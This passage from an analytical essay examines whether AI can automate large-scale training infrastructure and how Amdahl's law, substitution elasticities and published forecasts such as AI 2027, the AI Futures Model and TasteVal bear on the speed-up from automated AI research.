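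The reply also holds only if a lab can tell when its agents are ready. Before a lab can trust an agent to act alone, it needs to see the agent make a long series of correct decisions, and for hard failures someone has to judge whether each decision was correct. If few engineers can still do that, the test takes longer or its results are less reliable. Automating routine work early can therefore make the last step, letting agents act alone, harder even as the agents improve.

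Loss of skill also weakens the case for keeping people in charge. For example, approval might take 20 minutes and a mistake might waste ten hours. If lack of practice raises engineers' error rate from 2% to 10%, the accuracy an agent needs to act alone falls from 94.8% to about 87%. A lab might then give agents full control of its runs earlier than it expected because its engineers had become worse at the work.

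## What each view implies for forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasts of automated AI research estimate how much faster AI companies will improve their models once AI does most of the work. If people still have to keep the large training runs going, the speedup depends on how much of the other work has to wait for those people.

### Amdahl's law

The formula for how much a faster kernel speeds up a training step also applies to a whole lab. Computer scientists call it Amdahl's law. Suppose infrastructure engineering takes 15% of a lab's research effort, and AI makes everything else 10 times as fast. Out of every 100 hours, infrastructure still takes 15, the other 85 shrink to 8.5, and the total falls to 23.5:

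speed-up = 1 / (0.15 + 0.85/10) = 4.3

Infrastructure now takes 64% of the remaining time. Even if the other work took no time, the lab would be only 6.7 times as fast as before. Infrastructure's original 15% share is an assumption, since labs don't publish the real figure.

The value of automating infrastructure depends heavily on when it happens. If AI makes infrastructure work 10 times as fast while people still do everything else, the lab speeds up by only 16%. If AI has already made everything else 10 times as fast, the same improvement takes the lab from 4.3 times its original speed to 10 times.

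The example also assumes that staff can change jobs. If 15 of a lab's 100 employees work on infrastructure now, 64 would need to after the speed-up. A lab can't quickly turn 49 researchers into engineers who can trace a fault across 100,000 chips. If the original 15 were already fully occupied and every project needed their help, research would go no faster.

### When one kind of work can replace another

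Economists describe such cases with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For the same lab, it is:

research output = (0.15 × I^ρ + 0.85 × R^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here I is the amount of infrastructure work and R is the amount of other research work. Both equal 1 today. The number ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is zero if neither can replace the other at all. The table shows what happens if R rises to 10 and I stays at 1.

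| ρ | σ | Research output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0 | 1.0 | Every project needs a fixed amount of infrastructure work |
| −2 | 0.33 | 2.5 | Other work makes up for a little of the shortage |
| −1 | 0.5 | 4.3 | Same result as Amdahl's law |
| 0 | 1 | 7.1 | Other work makes up for much of the shortage |
| 1 | ∞ | 8.7 | Either kind of work can fully replace the other |

The same assumptions about AI's abilities can therefore mean either no speed-up or almost a ninefold one. A lab that is short of infrastructure engineers can partly compensate by testing more of its ideas in small experiments, which hardly need them, but small experiments can't replace all large ones. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One of them pointed out that some techniques work only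 at large scale. Training on human feedback, for instance, might not have improved GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-4.

The function also describes the trade-off between labour and compute. In the AI Futures Model, a prominent forecast of AI progress, the median estimate of ρ between coding labour and the compute for experiments is about −0.16, while the default between different coding tasks is −2. More labour can therefore make up for a good deal of missing compute, but extra work on one coding task hardly makes up for neglecting another. If ρ is negative, the supply of compute eventually limits the result, however much labour AI adds.

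Forecasters can partly avoid guessing σ if they know how much a lab's output has already grown. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* estimates that researchers who produce eight times as much code as before are about 2.8 times as productive, almost whatever σ is. If coding can't easily replace other work, researchers will have moved some of their hours out of coding, so each hour of coding must have sped up more than eightfold. If coding can easily replace other work, some of the extra code comes from spending more hours on coding. These shifts in hours almost exactly offset the direct effect of σ on the value of extra code.

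Infrastructure work has no comparable measure of output. A lab could count repairs, but ten times as many repairs might only mean the cluster broke ten times as often.

### How much infrastructure work faster research needs

The argument from Amdahl's law assumes that ten times as much research needs ten times as much infrastructure work. This is doubtful, because much of that work depends on how many chips a lab has. For example, a cluster of 100,000 chips breaks about as often when researchers produce ten good ideas a month as when they produce one.

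Other infrastructure work does grow with the pace of research. A new model design may need new kernels and a new way of dividing the model among chips, and every change can introduce bugs. Suppose the 15% is split evenly between this work and looking after the hardware, so that 7.5 of the lab's 100 staff stay on hardware and their workload doesn't change. A project used to take the other 92.5 staff 92.5 units of work. It now takes 16, with 7.5 for infrastructure and 8.5 for everything else, so the lab becomes 5.8 times as fast instead of 4.3.

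The infrastructure work that grows with research is also mostly software, where AI agents already do well. There is much less evidence that agents can diagnose intermittent hardware faults, but these faults increase with the number of chips, not the number of research ideas. So even if the late view is right about the hardest failures, infrastructure could be a less severe bottleneck than the simple calculation suggests.

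### How AI 2027 and its successor treat infrastructure

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how quickly AI would improve in the AI 2027 scenario after it mastered coding. They divide AI research into selecting experiments and implementing them. Implementation includes writing the code, running the experiment and monitoring it, so infrastructure engineering belongs there, though they don't estimate it separately. They expect implementation to be easier to automate than selection.

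Their first milestone is a "superhuman coder", which matches the best human coders, works 30 times as fast and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. They guess that it would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only about 5 times as fast, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to think about the results. They reach this figure by multiplying several factors:

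| Effect of a superhuman coder | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shifting compute quickly to the most urgent project | 1.5–3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2–2 |
| Wasting less compute | 1.2–2 |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1–1.5 |
| Shared blind spots, because the copies are alike | 0.8–1 |

Higher chip utilization is one of three ways to waste less compute, along with checking experiments for bugs in advance and watching them as they run. Multiplying the geometric means of the ranges gives a speed-up of 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5. Without any reduction in waste, the product would be 3.8. An AI that could do everything except infrastructure would therefore lose at most about a third of the estimated speed-up.

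The forecast holds training compute constant, and in its typical month, most of the company's compute goes to one big run already under way. It therefore doesn't cover whether AI could keep a much larger run going.

Critics have objected that AI research contains too many different activities for this approach. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a bet against Amdahl's Law*, someone replying on behalf of the forecast said that its milestones are meant to cover everything that researchers and engineers inside AI companies do to improve AI's research abilities. By that definition, a superhuman AI researcher can also operate a flagship run. If operating one is unusually hard, the milestone comes later, but the forecast includes no estimate of how much later. Another participant expected full automation to arrive at about the same time for everything except vision and physical tasks. If so, the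 order would hardly matter.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has since built a more detailed model. *AI Futures Model* (2025) tracks two skills, coding and research taste, which is the ability to set research directions, choose experiments and learn from their results. Infrastructure engineering isn't research taste, so it has to count as coding or be left out. The model also includes the compute available for experiments, which becomes the bottleneck as coding gets cheaper. Adding that limit delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about a year.

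The model's first milestone is now the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, and moves Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company could reach that point and still need a dozen people to step in when its flagship training run goes wrong, because the definition requires only that losing AI would hurt the company more than losing the engineers.

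Someone who holds the late view could use a setting in the AI Futures Model that determines whether AI masters all coding tasks at about the same level of ability or a few remain out of reach long after the rest. Handling rare failures in large runs would be among those few. But to choose a value, a forecaster would need to know how much more capable AI has to become to handle these failures.

In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project made its forecasting model more realistic by simulating the leading AI model's training run, because a better training method has no effect until a lab trains a model with it. This change makes very fast progress less likely in the forecast. One of the forecasters also gives a 25% chance that unknown steps that must happen one after another will make the period after the Automated Coder last at least six months. Long training runs are a known step of this kind.

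### Other forecasts

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model uses CES production functions for software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*). The model represents automation as a rising share of tasks. Infrastructure can be among the last of those tasks, but the model doesn't include a separate date for automating it.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson's later work with Houlden, begins after AI has automated AI research, so the order in which AI automated the tasks no longer matters. It estimates that software progress would then be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It gives about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least at first. This depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort.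 If r is above 1, each improvement in software makes the next one come sooner. The median estimate of r, adjusted for compute bottlenecks, is 1.2, close enough to 1 that a modest extra bottleneck could change the conclusion.

Forecasters also disagree about whether infrastructure counts as software progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* lists model designs, training methods, data and the software around a model, then adds "and so on". Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* explicitly includes better tools and technical infrastructure. A forecaster who uses past efficiency gains to predict future ones may therefore be counting infrastructure work unintentionally.

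Infrastructure could matter most in forecasts of very large speed-ups. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats AI research as one activity and forecasts that AI will do over 99% of it by late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. If the last 1% of the work stayed at human speed and everything else had to wait for it, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 100-fold. Gains as large as those METR projects would require AI to handle even rare failures, or research to continue without waiting for people to fix them.

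Data from inside labs doesn't yet separate the tasks well enough to improve these forecasts. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents into categories, and the largest in January 2026 was "research and infrastructure code". A rise in that category could mean better cluster software or more experiments.

### The ceiling on utilization

If AI did take over infrastructure early, the direct gain in compute would be limited, because no run can use more than 100% of its chips. Suppose AI raises a run's MFU from 40% to 70% and its effective training time from 90% to 99%:

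gain in useful compute = (70/40) × (99/90) = 1.9

A perfect run would get 2.8 times as much useful compute, with no further improvement possible. Even an MFU of 70% is ambitious, since a year of improvements to NVIDIA's software brought a test on 128 H100s to only 54%. Labs with badly tuned runs have more to gain. Beam's run, which started with an MFU of 21% and an effective training time of 77%, would get more than four times as much useful compute from the same improvement.

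Research would speed up by less than the gain in compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess, based on informal polls, that researchers at leading labs would work at 40% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. If the same relationship holds for increases, 1.9 times the compute would make research about 30% faster. In a poll about having ten times as much compute, respondents typically said research would go a little under twice as fast, which implies a gain of about 20% from 1.9 times the compute.

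A 1.9-fold gain is also small compared with the usual pace of progress. Hyperdimensional cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a lab's efficiency improves about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 1.9-fold gain equals less than six months of progress, and Amodei's estimate probably already includes some of it.

Infrastructure engineering also lets labs adopt new chips sooner. Suppose each generation of chips doubles a lab's compute, a new generation arrives every 18 months, and better engineering lets the lab use each one for large runs six months earlier. The lab would then have twice as much compute for 6 of every 18 months, or about 33% more on average. It would have to repeat the work for every generation to keep that advantage.

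Making larger clusters usable is the benefit with no fixed ceiling. At Meta, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs had a failure every 18 minutes and took up to 10 minutes to recover. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 180,000 would have a failure every 10 minutes, so with a 10-minute recovery the run would never make progress. The best size would be 90,000 GPUs, which would train half the time and do the work of 45,000 uninterrupted ones. Adding more would slow the run down. By the same calculation, cutting recovery to three minutes, as Meta's newer design did, raises the best size to 300,000. A forecast that counts only the gain in utilization would miss this, because a cluster of the best size trains 50% of the time in both cases.

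### If automation comes early

Early automation would also free engineers for other research. If the 15% of staff who work on infrastructure could all switch to that research and do it as well as the people already doing it, the lab would have 18% more people on it. Together with the gain in compute, that would make research about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. This speed-up would be useful, but it is far smaller than the fivefold one Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from automating all coding.

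Even this may be too high. One researcher whom Forethought interviewed said that labs already optimise their GPU use heavily, especially in large experiments. The results on kernels are consistent with this, since AlphaEvolve's improvement to code that specialists had already tuned saved only 1% of Gemini's training time.

Early automation would matter more if training runs became the slowest step in AI progress, as they might in the newer version of the AI Futures Model. With 1.9 times the useful compute, a 90-day run would take 47 days. A lab that did one run after another could train almost eight models a year instead of four, and would learn sooner which of its ideas worked at full scale. It could instead keep the runs at 90 days and train larger models, which would improve each model but not shorten the wait for it.

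### If automation comes late

Under late automation, small experiments would speed up much more than flagship runs. Forethought asked its interviewees to imagine a company where each employee had 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast. The interviewees expected AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with compute as the main limit. They also expected small experiments to gain the most, because coding time usually limits them. Large runs lose less time to coding mistakes, since researchers find most of them at small scale first.

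Promising ideas would then build up faster than the lab could use them. If flagship runs last 90 days and follow one another without a gap, an improvement waits 45 days on average for the next run. Labs can add some changes to a run in progress, as ByteDance's engineers often do, but they can't switch to a new model design halfway through.

A lab could put more changes into each run, but this would make failures harder to trace. Finding one bad change by repeated halving takes 7 tests for 100 changes and 10 for 1,000. If each test takes 17 hours, the three extra tests add about two days. Changes that cause trouble only in combination would be much harder to find, because halving the list can separate them and make the fault disappear.

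This would slow flagship runs but probably not stop them. During Gemini 2.5's training, failed recoveries and debugging the model took about 7.5% of the time. If faster research doubled those losses, a 90-day run would lose about another week. If a lab had too few skilled engineers to attempt larger runs at all, the delay would be far longer, and growth in both run size and the supply of useful compute would slow.

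Late automation would also make some evidence misleading. Tests of AI research, and the work researchers give to agents, mostly involve small experiments. Forecasters who extrapolate from these would overestimate how fast a lab's next main model will improve. The time between flagship runs and the size of the largest run a lab completes would be better signs of whether infrastructure was holding the lab back.

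### Whether judgement comes last

Many forecasts assume that AI will take over engineering before it takes over research judgement. The interviews in Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, support this in general but not for every part of infrastructure. Owen asked eight researchers about their work, and all of them thought that AI would automate coding and debugging before it could form hypotheses or analyse results. He sorted the tasks they described as follows:

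| Easier to automate | Unclear | Harder to automate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prototype code | Detailed planning of experiments | High-level planning |
| Debugging | Performance engineering | Analysing results |
| Monitoring training runs | Organising distributed training | |

Large-run engineering spans the first two columns. Organising distributed training, including investigating network and hardware problems, was unclear partly because so little of the necessary knowledge appears in models' training text. One researcher said much of their work was dealing with problems in large clusters, which a typical paper wouldn't mention. Another had to work out a chip's design in order to write faster code for it.

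Only two of the eight people described running experiments as a substantial task in itself, so the findings on infrastructure depend on very few people. The findings are also from 2024, when the best agents could do much less. GPT-6 Astra's results on kernels for OpenAI's own chips suggest that missing documentation is less of an obstacle to performance engineering than it seemed then.

The other half of the expected order, that judgement is automated last, now looks less certain. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. To separate this from coding ability, the tested model only describes each experiment. A second AI, the same in every test, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The eight tasks include selecting training data and training language models, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100.

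Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute, so it would typically need about 17 hours to reach a result that took the best expert 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above human level. An attempt by the model also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

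The test measures judgement in units of compute, so its result can be compared with the gain from better infrastructure. Replacing an expert with Opus 5.5 on these tasks is equivalent to having 2.3 times the compute, more than the 1.9 times gained by raising a run to 70% MFU and 99% effective training time. This comparison applies only to experiments, because choosing them well doesn't make a flagship run faster.

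TasteVal tests only part of research judgement. Its tasks come with a fixed problem and a clear score, so the models don't have to decide what is worth studying, and they get feedback quickly. Anthropic tested a different part with a benchmark called TASTE, which asks which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Its answers come from experienced researchers, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with them 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, only 10 points better than guessing. Judging untested proposals is like diagnosing a rare failure, because in both cases the right answer may stay unknown for a long time.

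The trend in TasteVal scores matters as much for forecasts as the latest score. The best models are reaching expert-level results much sooner, as their efficiency with compute has doubled about every three months since December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn put that efficiency trend into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. But the quality of the models' final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.
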